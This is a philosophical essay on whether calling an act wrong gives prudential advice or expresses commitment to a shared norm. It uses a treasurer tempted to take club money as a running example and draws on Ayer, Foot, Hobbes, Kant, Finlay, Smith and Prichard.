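# Whether moral judgments give prudential advice or express commitment to a shared norm

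## What is being said when an act is called wrong

A moral judgment is the thought that an act is right, wrong, required or permitted, or a statement expressing that thought. People mostly agree on which moral judgments to make in simple cases, but philosophers disagree about what a person is doing in making one. Their dispute belongs to metaethics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the study of what people in particular moral debates take for granted.

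Suppose the treasurer of a club has sole charge of its bank account and finds that she can take £500 from it for herself. She mentions this to a friend, who says, "That would be wrong."

The friend may have warned her: taking the money will cost her more than it is worth, in ways she hasn't reckoned with. He may have reported a fact about the act, much as if he had told her that it was illegal. Or he may have spoken as someone who lives under the same rule, the rule against helping yourself to money that other people have trusted you to look after, and who is now holding her to it. (He need not belong to the club for that. The rule isn't one of the club's own.)

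Different replies suit these readings. "Nobody will ever know, and I need the money" at least answers a warning, and "The club has owed me £500 since the spring" disputes the facts. "You kept the raffle money last year" does neither. It would be an odd reply to someone who had merely passed on information, yet people constantly reply this way, which is some evidence that they hear "wrong" as coming from someone who shares a rule with them. The evidence is weak, since people also reply this way to a smoker who advises them to quit.

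### Some terms

The definition of a moral judgment covers thoughts as well as statements, because a treasurer may think "I ought not to take the money" and never tell anyone. Faraci and McPherson (2017), in *Ethical Judgment and Motivation*, start from this first-person case, in which someone facing a hard choice asks what she ought to do and others expect her to act on her answer. Psychologists tend to start from the onlooker. Malle (2021) defines moral judgments as the evaluations a perceiver makes in response to the violation of a moral norm, and warns that researchers have used the term for quite different things, which he sorts into four classes. His definition already includes a norm, so it is not by itself evidence that people who judge an act wrong have a norm in mind.

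Prudence is concern for the agent's own good over time, and an imprudent act serves that good badly. Spending next month's rent on a weekend away is imprudent even if the weekend is lovely and it harms no one else.

A norm, such as "Return what you borrow", is a standard that requires, permits or forbids conduct and by which people criticise one another. If most people in a town shop on Saturdays, that is only a regularity, and a woman who shops on Tuesdays is not open to criticism for it. Accepting a norm means, roughly, being disposed to follow it, to criticise breaches of it and to treat criticism under it as fair.

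Expressing a state of mind differs from reporting it. In an example from LibreTexts' *Expressive meaning*, a person who says "I just felt a sudden sharp pain" describes what he feels, while a person who says "Ouch!" expresses it. Unlike the description, "Ouch!" can't be false, though it can be insincere. The philosopher A. J. Ayer applied this distinction to morals in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), using a case close to the treasurer's. He held that someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states no more than if he had said "You stole that money." In his view, the word "wrongly" works like a tone of horror, showing the speaker's disapproval without asserting that he disapproves.

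*Expression for Expressivists* (Schroeder 2008) sets out two difficulties with the view that the friend's words simply report his disapproval. If "that would be wrong" meant "I disapprove of that", then the sentence "if I didn't disapprove of it, it wouldn't be wrong" would be true whoever said it, and nobody has that kind of control over right and wrong. And if a second friend told the treasurer that taking the money was not wrong, each friend would have to grant that the other had spoken truly, since each would have described his own attitude correctly. The same problems would arise for "grass is green" if it meant "I believe that grass is green". The idea behind expressivism, the family of theories that Schroeder examines, is that "murder is wrong" expresses disapproval in the same way that "grass is green" expresses belief, without reporting the speaker's state of mind.

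The remaining distinction comes from Kant. A hypothetical requirement binds only those who have a certain aim, while a categorical one is meant to bind people whatever their aims. Philippa Foot's *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* supplied the standard illustrations in the early 1970s. If we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train because we believe he is going home, we have to take back the "should" when we learn that he is going somewhere else. Now suppose a club secretary tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room. The secretary does not take this back on learning that the man is resigning tomorrow and cares nothing for his reputation in the club, because the rule is enough to support the "should".

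Kant classed prudential advice as hypothetical because he thought that everyone necessarily desires their own happiness. Foot doubts that everyone does, but keeps the grouping for convenience. She counts as hypothetical both what a man should do because he wants something and what he should do because it is in his interest. The two can conflict, as when someone wants above all to finish a book that is ruining his health.

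By this test, "that would be wrong" works like the secretary's rule. If the treasurer shows that the £500 would suit her very well, the friend does not have to withdraw what he said.

### Meaning, use and the reason to comply

Much of the argument over moral judgments goes wrong because people don't distinguish what such a judgment means, what speakers use it to do, and what reason anyone has to comply with it.

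Outside morals, it is easy to distinguish what a sentence means from what a speaker uses it to do. If the friend had said "The auditors are coming on Friday", he would have been warning her by talking about auditors, but nobody would conclude that the sentence means "I warn you". Philosophers have been more tempted to draw that kind of conclusion about moral words. Ayer thought that such words serve to stimulate action as well as to express feeling, and he ranked them by the force of the command they carry, with "it is your duty" the most emphatic, "you ought" weaker, and "it is good" little more than a suggestion. R. M. Hare held that moral words prescribe conduct. John Searle, arguing against Hare in a passage that *Meaning and Deeds* quotes, agreed that people characteristically commend something when they call it good, but called it a fallacy to infer that this explains what "good" means.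 *The Speech Act Fallacy Fallacy* reports his test, which is that an analysis must let a word mean the same thing in every kind of sentence where it can occur.

The treasurer's case shows why the test bites:

1. If taking the money would be wrong, getting the bookkeeper to take it would be wrong.
2. Taking the money would be wrong.
3. So getting the bookkeeper to take it would be wrong.

The argument is valid, so "taking the money would be wrong" must mean the same in line 1 as in line 2. But someone who asserts only line 1 hasn't condemned, warned or advised anybody. So the meaning of those words can't just be the act of condemning or warning that a speaker performs with line 2. Philosophers call this the Frege–Geach problem, after Gottlob Frege and Peter Geach. Expressivists reply with a different account of "if", on which it builds a complex state of mind out of simpler ones. Schroeder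 allows that this explains how the words keep one meaning in both lines, but thinks it an open question whether expressivists can also explain why the argument is valid. The problem is usually raised against expressivists, but it also applies to anyone who infers that moral words mean advice simply because people use them to advise.

Whether someone has reason to comply is a separate question, which Foot illustrates with etiquette. The rule that one answers a third-person invitation in the third person applies even to a guest who thinks it nonsense, but it doesn't follow that he has any reason to obey it. Foot argues that moral judgments likewise apply to people regardless of what they want, which leaves open whether those people have reason to do as they are told. Someone who sees no reason to obey moral rules can, she says, "be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency".

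Foot's *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative* discusses a man who asks why he shouldn't steal when he can get away with it. The usual answer is that life goes worse for everybody where nothing can safely be left unwatched. That gives him a reason if he cares how others fare. If he doesn't, and he acts only on what he wants or what benefits him, he will say that he has no reason, but the "should" still applies to him. Foot therefore treats the moral "should" as non-hypothetical in its use but hypothetical in its power to give reasons. She later abandoned this position, which had critics from the start. Beck (1971) replied on Kant's behalf that logic is full of categorical imperatives, so an "ought" that doesn't depend on anyone's desires is less mysterious than she made it seem. Even if Beck is right, Foot's example shows that explaining how "should" works doesn't settle whether it gives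 people reasons.

A person can also have a reason to do something without being required to do it. Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, points out that she can give a philosophy student from another department excellent reasons to take a logic course, but the student is still not required to take it. Her own department can require its students to take the course, even if they see no point in it. She uses the comparison to explain Thomas Hobbes and Samuel Pufendorf, two seventeenth-century writers who thought that moral rules were useful but denied that usefulness made them obligatory. Pufendorf wrote that without God, people might follow moral precepts as they follow a doctor's prescriptions, but the precepts would not be laws.

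Korsgaard calls the question of what justifies morality's claims on us "the normative question", and she separates it from any explanation of how moral practices arose. Suppose, as some readers took Bernard Mandeville to be saying, that politicians invented virtue to keep people in line. That might be a reasonable explanation, but Korsgaard objects that nobody who believed it would go on giving up their heart's desire for the sake of virtue. A theory of meaning can also leave the normative question unanswered. Ayer can explain every word the friend used without giving the treasurer any idea why she should listen. *Defining Normativity* (2025) asks whether philosophers who call things "normative" are talking about the same subject, since the word may apply to language and thought or to facts and properties. Its author is fairly hopeful that they are.

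### The two accounts

On the advice account, a moral judgment is a claim about what would serve the agent's interests or, in a weaker version, the agent's aims. When a friend tells a treasurer that it would be wrong to take the money, the friend means that taking it would go against the treasurer's interests or, in the weaker version, her aims.

On the participatory account, a moral judgment expresses the speaker's commitment to a norm as a member of a community that shares it. The friend speaks as someone bound by the rule and addresses the treasurer as someone bound by it too.

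Each account is a family of views, and an objection to one version may not apply to the others. Some views are close to both accounts. Foot thought it plausible that advice always uses the hypothetical "should", and she granted that our moral "should" is not hypothetical, so she did not hold that moral judgments, as people now make them, are advice. But she also thought that we could switch to the hypothetical "should" and lose almost nothing. Her model was a group of people who share an aim, such as preventing war, and who tell one another what they should do without adding "because we want peace". They would not say that a shopkeeper should move his premises merely because his business got in the way of their projects. Such talk belongs to a group, as on the participatory account, and depends on what the members want, as on the weaker advice account.

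Neither account corresponds exactly to one of the standard positions in metaethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, cognitivists hold that moral statements express beliefs and can be true or false. Realists add that many of them are true in a robust sense, and error theorists that they are all false. Expressivists hold that moral statements express other kinds of attitude, such as disapproval or, in Allan Gibbard's 1990 theory, the acceptance of norms. Relativists make the truth of a moral judgment depend on the standards of some person or group. The advice account in its plainest form is cognitivist, since "this will go badly for you" expresses a belief that may be mistaken. A realist about what is good for people can hold it. The participatory account is closest to Gibbard's expressivism, with a community added, but it also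 has relativist versions, on which the friend's words are true if the norms he shares with the treasurer forbid the act. Hybrid accounts are also possible, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* (2012) notes that these give moral sentences both a descriptive and an expressive meaning.

So the two accounts need not disagree about whether moral judgments can be true. Ayer thought they could be neither true nor false, and accepted that two people who differ over whether stealing is wrong do not, strictly, contradict each other. Most later expressivists have wanted more than this, and many allow moral judgments to be true in a deflationary sense, on which calling "taking the money is wrong" true adds nothing of substance to saying that taking it is wrong. A participatory theorist can take the same view, and an advice theorist does not need it. Both can agree that the friend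 told the treasurer something true, but disagree about whether he was looking after her interests or holding her to a rule.

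## Moral judgments as advice about what serves the agent

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes blamed a good deal of confusion on the fact that advice and orders often come in the same words, such as "Do this." He told them apart by the reason that goes with the words. A man who commands expects his own will to be reason enough, while a man who gives counsel argues from the benefit to the hearer. The counsellor may secretly be after something for himself, but he has to present his advice as being for the hearer's good.

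If the friend who told the treasurer that it would be wrong to take the £500 was giving her counsel, she has no duty to follow it. Hobbes thought that a promise of obedience could oblige someone to carry out a command, but that nobody could be obliged to follow counsel, "because the hurt of not following it is his own". If someone promised to follow counsel, he thought, it would become a command.

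Hobbes's moral rules look more like advice than commands. He called them laws of nature, and they include keeping one's agreements, showing gratitude, pardoning people who repent and claiming no right that one would refuse to others. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, the fifteenth chapter of *Leviathan*, he argued for them from what people want. People call "good" whatever they have an appetite for. Since their appetites differ, they disagree about what is good, which leads to quarrels and finally to war. But everyone agrees that peace is good, so everyone should also agree that justice, gratitude and the rest are good, because they are the means to peace. Hobbes ended the chapter by saying that people were wrong to call these rules laws. They are "conclusions, or theorems concerning what conduceth to the conservation and defence of themselves", whereas law in the strict sense is the word of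 somebody who has a right to command.

Like prudential advice, Hobbes's laws of nature stop requiring action when following them would harm the agent. Hobbes held that they always oblige people to want them to take effect, but don't always oblige people to act on them, because a man who kept his promises where nobody else did would only make himself a prey to others. He also thought that the law of nature forbids drunkenness, and he left drunkenness out of his discussion only because it ruins individuals and has no bearing on civil society. On this view, drinking too much and breaking an agreement are both forbidden because they harm the person who does them.

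Hobbes, though, defined injustice as the failure to perform a covenant, not as what is bad for the agent. Even his "Fool", who asks why he should keep an agreement when breaking it pays, calls the breach unjust and disputes only that it is against reason. Hobbes also classed the scriptural "Steal not" as a command, because the reason to obey it is God's will, and "Sell all thou hast; give it to the poor" as counsel, because the reason to follow it is the reward of treasure in heaven. So he offers a theory of the reasons people have to be just. Someone who wants an advice account of moral judgments can adopt his theorems, but has to add that people who call an act wrong are stating one of them.

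Kant also wrote about counsel, which he separated from morality. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he distinguished "rules of skill", "counsels of prudence" and "commands (laws) of morality", and held that only a law carries unconditional necessity. Rules of skill concern what is good for some purpose a person might have, such as bisecting a line. Counsels of prudence concern what is good for a purpose people actually have, their own happiness. Moral commands make no reference to a purpose. An advice theorist must either deny that such commands exist or argue that they are really counsels, addressed to some purpose the hearer has.

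In his early lectures, Kant said that if morality consisted of hypothetical imperatives, the principle of truth-telling would be "If it harms thee to lie do not lie". Foot, who quotes this, thinks Kant made his task too easy by assuming that advice could only be about the hearer's own pleasure or happiness. He assumed this because he believed that people always pursue their own pleasure or happiness when they are not acting out of respect for the moral law. Without this assumption, advice can be about whatever the hearer cares about, which may include other people.

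### What an adviser does

Kim (2025), in *How to Guide with Words*, argues that the speaker's intention is what makes an utterance advice, since the same words could have been an order or a plain statement of fact. Orders, requests and advice are all directives, utterances that aim to get the hearer to do something, but they differ in whose sake they are for. A command is typically for the speaker's sake, while advice is for the hearer's, and the adviser intends to guide the hearer's thinking and leave the decision to them. Kim compares an adviser to a guide in an art gallery, whose tour visitors may join or leave as they like. A lawyer who recommends that a client comply with trade law is giving advice, but a police officer who tells a driver to step out of the car is not.

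Some philosophers require less of an adviser than this. Joseph Raz held that advice mainly conveys information, so that "I advise you to apply to Balliol" amounts to "Balliol is your best choice". Eric Wiland, whose book on advice Kim discusses at length, replies with the example of a father who tells his child, "You ought to apologise to your mother." The father may well want his child to believe this, but his ultimate aim is an apology. Wiland concludes that an adviser must intend to direct someone towards an action, and he refuses to count "If I were you, I would, but do what you want" as advice in the full sense. Kim finds this too strict. A teacher who tells her class that the exam is difficult has advised them to study, if that was her intention. On Raz's view, the treasurer's friend could have advised her without caring what she does about the money, whereas Kim requires him at least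 to be trying to help her decide.

Advice can also fail as a speech act. J. L. Austin, who founded speech act theory, distinguished misfires, in which the speaker fails to perform the act, from abuses, in which the speaker performs it insincerely. Kim thinks that advice misfires when the speaker lacks standing, the position that entitles someone to advise, which is distinct from being right about the facts. The hearer can confer this standing even on someone without expertise, which is one reason unsolicited advice so often goes badly.

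Hobbes's account of good advice is still useful. He required that a counsellor have no interests that conflict with those of the person he advises, explain the consequences of the act in plain language and with careful reasoning, and keep to matters he has experience of. He distrusted metaphors because they stir up passion, and distrusted vehemence even more because a man who presses his advice that hard is usually thinking of himself. Marina Sbisà, whose work on speech acts Kim revises, counts advice as good if it is apt to help the hearer reach their goals within whatever other constraints apply.

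Kim accepts something like Sbisà's test for ordinary advice but not for moral advice. If someone asks how to lie effectively and the answer works, the advice was prudentially good, but a moral adviser would have told them not to lie. Wiland marks the difference by calling advice about how to do something "hypothetical" and advice about what to do "categorical", since only the first presupposes that the hearer has a certain end.

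Kim's theory therefore supports the advice account less than one might expect from a book about moral advice. She holds that people can advise one another about morality, and that they do so for morality's sake as well as the hearer's. The advice account makes the more ambitious claim that people who call an act wrong are advising the agent about the agent's own interests or aims rather than about morality. Kim also deliberately sets aside the question of what moral words mean. P. H. Nowell-Smith, whom she quotes, went further in 1954, saying that choosing and advising others to choose were the central activities for which people use moral language. But his claim is also about use and, like the friend's remark about the auditors, doesn't settle what the words mean.

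Kim agrees with Hobbes that the hearer may decline, but she can't give his reason. Hobbes said that a person who ignores counsel hurts only himself, but if the treasurer ignores her friend and takes the money, the club loses £500. Kim's reason is that an adviser respects the hearer's autonomy, including the freedom to make mistakes, and invites her to deliberate without demanding that she comply. Wiland adds that advisers impose no sanctions, though he admits that "I told you so" comes close. Stephen Darwall, who thinks that morality does involve demands, agrees that advisers make none. So the treasurer doesn't wrong her friend by ignoring his advice. She may well wrong the club, but that complaint isn't the adviser's to make.

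### From the hearer's interests to the hearer's aims

The simplest version of the advice account holds that "that would be wrong" means that the act would make the agent's own life worse. The obvious objection is that wrongdoing can benefit the agent, which Hobbes and, much later, David Gauthier tried to rebut.

Foot came close to this view in "Moral Beliefs", from the late 1950s, where she thought it necessary to show that virtue benefits the virtuous person. Justice was the hard case, since a just person must be ready to act against their own interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Philippa Foot*, she defended justice by its general contribution to self-interest, without claiming that every just act benefits the agent. In a 1972 footnote, she withdrew the requirement to show that virtue benefits the virtuous person. By then, she thought that a man who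 demanded that morality be a matter of self-interest would be a poor example of a moral man, and that someone who is honest only because it benefits them lacks the virtue of honesty.

Foot instead defended a morality that depends on people's aims, which vary widely. A man who wants his coffee hot should warm the jug. A woman who wants to be a respectable philosopher should get up in the morning and do some work, even on days when that aim doesn't move her. People also get aims from devotion to a family, a country or a cause, or from simply wanting others not to suffer. Foot insisted on the difference between wanting another person's happiness for the sake of one's own and just wanting it. Someone who just wants it can take advice on how to bring it about, and that advice will have nothing to do with what is good for him.

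Honesty is harder than charity to explain in terms of the agent's aims, because it has no single aim comparable to charity's aim of the good of others. Foot suggests that an honest man may care about the good that honest dealing does in a community, and may also want to live openly and in good faith with his neighbours. The second aim gives him a reason to be honest even in the rare case where he can foresee no good coming of it.

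Foot pictures people with such aims as "volunteers banded together to fight for liberty and justice". Kant had thought it conceited to see oneself as a volunteer in the army of duty, since people's desires may lead them away from it. *Volunteers and Conscripts* (Krishna 2020) takes its title from this contrast. Foot grants that volunteers may stop caring, but replies that the people of Leningrad held out through the siege even though only their fellow citizens' loyalty, which might have failed, stood between them and the Germans. As far as she knows, that thought didn't trouble them. The example shows that people can rely on commitments they might not have had, but not what to say to someone who never had them.

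Foot says in a footnote that if advice always depends on the hearer's desires or interests, then people can give moral advice only to someone who is interested in morality, and she believes this is correct. Yet she also holds that the moral "should" applies to everyone. So on her view, a thief with no interest in morality shouldn't steal, but telling him so isn't advice. She offers a theory about reasons and a proposal for changing the language. Kim is a little more hopeful about the thief. She thinks moral advice usually assumes that the hearer cares at least somewhat about doing the right thing, but that people also give it in the hope of reaching a latent concern.

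Stephen Finlay, by contrast, has a theory of what the words mean. As Finlay (2014), in *The pragmatics of normative disagreement*, puts it, to say that someone ought to do a thing is roughly to say that some implicit end is more likely to come about if she does it than if she does anything else instead. Writing *e* for the end, *s* for the agent and *φ* for the act, "*s* ought to *φ*" is true when

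P(*e* | *s* does *φ*) > P(*e* | *s* does *ψ*), for every alternative *ψ*.

Finlay (2008), in *Oughts and ends*, builds this view from the "ought" of prediction, as in "the train ought to be here by now", and explains that "ought" by probability. Adding "in order that" turns a prediction into an instrumental "ought", such as "in order that the club can pay its bills, the treasurer ought to leave the money alone". Finlay (2014), in *Confusion of Tongues*, extends the approach to "good" and "reason", and argues that all these words can be defined in entirely non-normative terms.

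The formula states a fact about probabilities, which isn't advice by itself. Alex Gregory's review of *Confusion of Tongues* has an example of how such a fact becomes advice. Someone in a library is kicking a photocopier that won't work, and a bystander says, "To make it scan, you have to log in first." Strictly, the sentence means only that the copier won't scan unless the user has logged in. But the bystander is using it to recommend logging in, and the person kicking the machine will take it that way.

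This gives Finlay a good answer to the Frege–Geach problem, which simpler advice theories fail to solve. When a speaker puts "ought" in an "if" clause, the word keeps its meaning, but the speaker no longer uses it to recommend anything. The argument about the bookkeeper is therefore as valid as any other argument about what makes an outcome more or less likely, as long as every line concerns the same end.

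However, the end in the formula need not be the hearer's. The treasurer ought to leave the money alone in order that the club can pay its bills, even if she would like it to go bankrupt. Finlay treats moral statements to people like her as rhetorical uses of the instrumental "ought". People normally leave an end unmentioned because they assume everyone present shares it, so a speaker who leaves it unmentioned to someone who plainly doesn't share it is pressuring her to adopt it. That may explain well why the club secretary doesn't take back his "should", but a speaker who presses someone to change her aims is no longer advising her about the aims she has. Finlay's theory therefore covers moral advice without implying that every moral judgment is advice.

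### Advice from a better-informed self

People's aims often rest on mistakes. In Bernard Williams's example, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin. Advice on how to mix it with tonic would fit what he wants to do, but following that advice would poison him. Williams concluded in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979) that the man has no reason to drink the petrol. On his view, a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from their existing motivations could lead them to do it, and sound deliberation corrects false beliefs. These motivations include loyalties and projects as well as appetites, so this is not a theory of self-interest.

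Williams connected reasons with advice. Kim quotes him on advice in the "if I were you" mode, in which the adviser takes up the other person's perspective and hopes to point out what that person has reason to do. But Williams didn't extend this to moral judgments generally. He considered a man who treats his wife badly and whose motivations include nothing that could lead him to treat her better. Williams thought we can call this man cruel, selfish and brutal even though he may have no reason to change. He distinguished whether an act is wrong from whether the agent has reason to avoid it, and thought only the latter depended on what the agent could come to want.

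Peter Railton's idealised adviser is part of a theory of what is good for a person, which he proposed in 1986. On this theory, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances and made no errors of reasoning. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and homesick in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, and milk will make him worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. The self-interest version needs an account of interests that doesn't simply take the agent's word for what they are, and Railton's theory provides one. But Railton tied moral rightness to what would be rational from a social point of view, with everyone's interests counting equally, and did not think that "wrong" means "bad for the agent".

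Michael Smith comes closest to a theory of moral judgments in these terms. He starts by asking whether the ideal self should set an example or give advice, and uses a case in which the two differ. A squash player is so angry after a humiliating defeat that he wants to hit his opponent with his racket. His ideal, fully rational self would walk over and shake hands, but if the actual player tried to follow that example, he would hit his opponent in the face. The ideal self, knowing how angry he is, would advise him to leave the court.

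In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith extends this to what is right. Roughly, an act is right in certain circumstances if all of us, were we fully rational, would want people to do it in those circumstances. He expects fully rational people to converge on the same desires, whatever they started out wanting, and this convergence makes the resulting requirements categorical. Without it, there would be no moral facts of the kind that people take themselves to be discussing. Williams did not expect such convergence, and he thought advice had to start from the hearer's existing motivations.

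So as the ideal adviser's views depend more on full rationality, the advice can apply to more people, but it is less obviously about what the hearer cares about. The treasurer can reasonably ask why she should listen to an imaginary woman whose desires may be nothing like hers. Kate Manne, whom Kim cites, holds that the ideal adviser should persuade or recommend, and never issue what amount to commands. That is hard to reconcile with Smith's convergence claim, which implies that the treasurer cannot rationally reject the advice.

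### Why the treasurer listens

The advice account is strongest in explaining why moral judgments affect what people do. Suppose the treasurer wants the club to do well, and her friend's remark shows her that taking the money would damage it. Her hesitation is no more mysterious than people logging in to photocopiers once they know they have to. The friend may also see something she can't. Alison Hills, in a passage Kim quotes, says that moral advice matters partly because people's own desires and emotions can lead them astray when they are deciding what to do.

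An explanation that appeals to an ideal adviser needs an extra step, from what the treasurer would want to what she wants now. Smith replies that it would be incoherent for her to believe that, if fully rational, she would want to leave the money alone, and yet not want to do so. But people are often incoherent, so he expects moral judgments to motivate them only insofar as they are rational.

On this account, "Why should I?" also has an answer. On the simplest version, it is "Because you will be worse off otherwise". On the others, the friend can point to something the treasurer wants, or would want if she knew more. If she keeps asking, he will eventually reach an aim she has for its own sake, and Foot sees no way to give a further reason for it. The friend therefore has nothing more to say to someone who has no such aim, but Foot doubts that defenders of other accounts do either. She asks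 what "ought" means in the claim that one ought to be moral. If it means "morally ought", the claim is trivial. If it means "prudentially ought", morality is answerable to the agent's interests after all. People who want a third kind of "ought", tied to no system of rules and to nobody's aims, have never explained to her what it means.

People feel that moral requirements bind them regardless of what they want. Foot suggests that this feeling comes from how strictly they were taught morality. Someone can feel as if he is falling without believing that he is moving downwards, and nobody would infer that there is a special kind of falling to explain the sensation. In the same way, she thinks, people can feel that they have to do what morality requires without there being any special sense in which they have to. Strict teaching could explain the feeling, but the falling analogy is no evidence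 that it does, and a Kantian can reply that people sometimes feel bound by moral requirements because those requirements do bind them.

If Foot is right, philosophers can explain moral judgments without supposing that there are moral facts beyond facts about people and what they want. Finlay has the same aim. The USC Dornsife description of his book *Confusion of Tongues* suggests that normative thought may just be a product of our nature as intelligent animals with contingent and conflicting desires. In his review of the book, Matthew Chrisman questions whether Finlay has really reduced the normative to the natural. The formula leaves room for doubt, because someone who believes in irreducible moral facts can accept that an "ought" is relative to an end and add that there are some ends everyone ought to have. Finlay would analyse that last "ought" as relative to a further end, and his opponent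 would reject that analysis.

The self-interest version faces this dispute too. Everyone believes that some things are good for people and others bad, but what is good for a person is also an evaluative matter and needs explaining as much as wrongness does. Railton's definition tries to explain it in terms of what a person would want if fully informed and free of error. This works only if those conditions can be spelled out without saying what the person ought to want.

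## The objection that wrongness is not imprudence

Critics of the advice account object that an act can be wrong without being bad for the person who does it. The treasurer's friend said that taking the £500 would be wrong, so even if Railton has correctly defined what is good for her, he may not have told her what she wanted to know.

It is easy to state this objection in a form that proves nothing. Many acts are both wrong and imprudent, but an advice theorist expects that. Nor is it enough that people can think an act wrong without having considered whether it pays. People talked about water long before anyone knew that it was H₂O, and wrongness and imprudence might be one thing under two names in the same way. The objector needs a further premise, that the act would still be wrong if it became prudent:

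1. If being wrong is the same as being against the agent's interests, an act that stops being against the agent's interests stops being wrong.
2. Some acts would still be wrong if they stopped being against the agent's interests.
3. So being wrong is not the same as being against the agent's interests.

The argument is valid, and nobody who holds the self-interest version of the advice account can reject line 1. That leaves line 2.

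### The treasurer's odds

Suppose the treasurer gains £500 if nobody finds out and loses £5,000 if somebody does. If *p* is the chance that somebody finds out, her expected gain in pounds is

500(1 − *p*) − 5,000*p* = 500 − 5,500*p*.

Her average gain from the theft is zero when *p* is 1/11, or about 9%. If the auditors are coming on Friday and *p* is 50%, the theft costs her £2,250 on average, and a friend who cares about her interests should tell her to leave the money alone. If the auditors have just left and *p* is 1%, the theft gains her £445 on average, and the same kind of advice from the same friend should be to take the money.

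Hardly anyone would conclude that the theft had stopped being wrong. If the friend said "That would be wrong" when he thought the auditors were coming, he has nothing to take back when he learns that they have already been. Changing the sums would move the point at which the prudential advice reverses, but wouldn't remove it. A treasurer who can't afford to lose £5,000 should want the chance of losing it to be lower than 1 in 11, and if the loss were £500,000, the advice would reverse at 1 in 1,001.

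| | Imprudent | Not imprudent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | She takes the club's £500 just before an audit | She takes it when there is a 1% chance that anyone will find out |
| Not wrong | She bets £500 of her own savings on a horse she knows nothing about | She claims back the £12 she spent on stamps for the club |

If wrongness were the same as imprudence, every wrong act would be imprudent and every imprudent act would be wrong. An advice theorist can accept that some imprudent acts are not wrong. Perhaps moral judgments are only the branch of prudential advice about how to treat other people, just as dietary advice is the branch about food. Hobbes's treatment of drunkenness suggests something like this.

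Philosophers disagree about whether people can wrong themselves. In his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume held that heavy drinking is a vice only because it damages the drinker, and that nobody could be blamed for drinking heavily if liquor were as harmless as water. In *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912), H. A. Prichard thought that people would call it foolish, not wrong, to hurt oneself for no reason, but he also thought that people have an obligation to overcome their own timidity and greed.

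The top right cell is harder to explain away. If moral judgments are one kind of advice about what is imprudent, they can't include a warning against a prudent act, however that kind is defined.

### Gyges, the Fool and the knave

In Plato's *The Republic*, Glaucon describes a case in which wrongdoing carries no risk. A shepherd called Gyges finds a ring that makes him invisible, and he uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon, arguing for a view he doesn't hold, claims that a just man with such a ring would behave no better, because everyone believes that injustice benefits the person who commits it. He may be wrong about what a just man would do, but he also describes how people would react to someone who had the ring and never touched what belonged to others. They would think him "a most wretched idiot", yet praise him to one another's faces. The praise would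 be insincere, since they would only want to protect themselves from injustice. But praising him as just while thinking him an idiot would make no sense if "just" meant "good at looking after himself".

Glaucon then imagines a just man whom everyone believes to be unjust, and who ends up on the rack, blinded and impaled. He compares him with an unjust man whom everyone believes to be just, and who gets public offices, good marriages and profitable contracts. Readers can easily tell which man is just, but Socrates has the hard job of showing that the just man is happier. Glaucon's brother Adeimantus adds that parents and tutors always recommend justice for the reputation and rewards it brings. If he is right, the Greeks taught morality largely as prudential advice, and he complains that this taught the young to care about seeming just.

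Hobbes's Fool wants to break his agreements whenever doing so benefits him, above all when he could gain a kingdom and no longer need to fear anyone. Hobbes gives two replies in *Of Other Laws of Nature*. The first is that an act that can be expected to destroy the agent doesn't become reasonable just because it happens to benefit him. The second is that nobody can survive a state of war without allies. A man who breaks his word, and so declares that he thinks it reasonable to do so, can join or stay in a society only if the others misjudge him, and he can't count on that.

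In the treasurer's terms, Hobbes argues that *p* is never safely low and that the loss is enormous. That may well have been true of a man without allies in a civil war. But this claim about the odds doesn't help with the case where the odds are good. The argument also works best against someone who reveals his principles, which the treasurer won't do.

Hume gives the Fool's position to a calmer character, the "sensible knave". The knave agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule, but he makes an exception when he can add a good deal to his fortune without doing much harm to society. Hume remarks with some satisfaction that knaves who mean to cheat in moderation often give in to a bigger temptation and lose their reputations. But he doesn't say this must happen, and he admits that if a man thinks the knave's reasoning needs an answer, it will be hard to find one that convinces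 him. He never suggests that the knave's exceptions are therefore innocent. He has already explained why people approve of virtue, and he treats their "interested obligation" to be virtuous as a further question.

One could distrust verdicts about cases like these. Nobody owns a ring of invisibility, and people who are told that the risk is 1% may not quite believe it, and so judge the theft as they judge ordinary thefts, many of which end badly. This worry is fair about Gyges but less convincing about the knave, whose opportunities are ordinary. And if people's verdicts depended on the risk, one would expect them at least to waver as the risk fell from 50% to 1%.

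### Prichard and the wrong question

Prichard thought that even a complete answer to the knave would answer the wrong question. People feel the force of their obligations, he says, until they notice how much they must give up to meet them. Then they ask, "Why should I do these things?", and want proof that they really ought to. In his view Plato, Butler, Hutcheson, Paley and Mill all tried to give this proof by showing that doing one's duty makes one happy. Plato had to show that justice is one's own good because he set out to refute the thesis that it is another person's.

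Suppose the proof succeeds, and the treasurer learns that honesty will make her happier. According to Prichard, this "only makes us want to keep" our engagements. She will stop hesitating, but she still won't have learned that she ought to leave the money alone. Her hesitation would also have ended if she had won the lottery and no longer wanted the £500, and nobody would call that a proof of her duty. Prichard thought Kant had seen this when he separated categorical from hypothetical imperatives, but that Kant should never have called the hypothetical ones imperatives.

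Prichard thinks nothing more basic explains why people ought to do their duty. Hurka (2014) notes in *Underivative Duty* that philosophers from Henry Sidgwick to A. C. Ewing shared Prichard's most important views, and that he often put them more forcefully. Prichard allows people to ask "Why should I?" when they have only half a description of the act. For example, someone might ask why they should give a certain man a present. Once they remember that he did them a kindness and that the present would repay it, Prichard thinks they see the obligation as directly as they see that a three-sided figure has three angles. The treasurer might likewise ask what is wrong with moving £500 from one account to another. The reply "It's money that other people trusted you to look after" completes the description, and in Prichard's view nothing is left to prove.

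He also separated the act from the motive. Someone who pays his bills because he is afraid of the county court has still done what he ought to do. So the treasurer who leaves the money alone purely because she is afraid of the auditors has done the right thing, though her fear has no bearing on why it was right.

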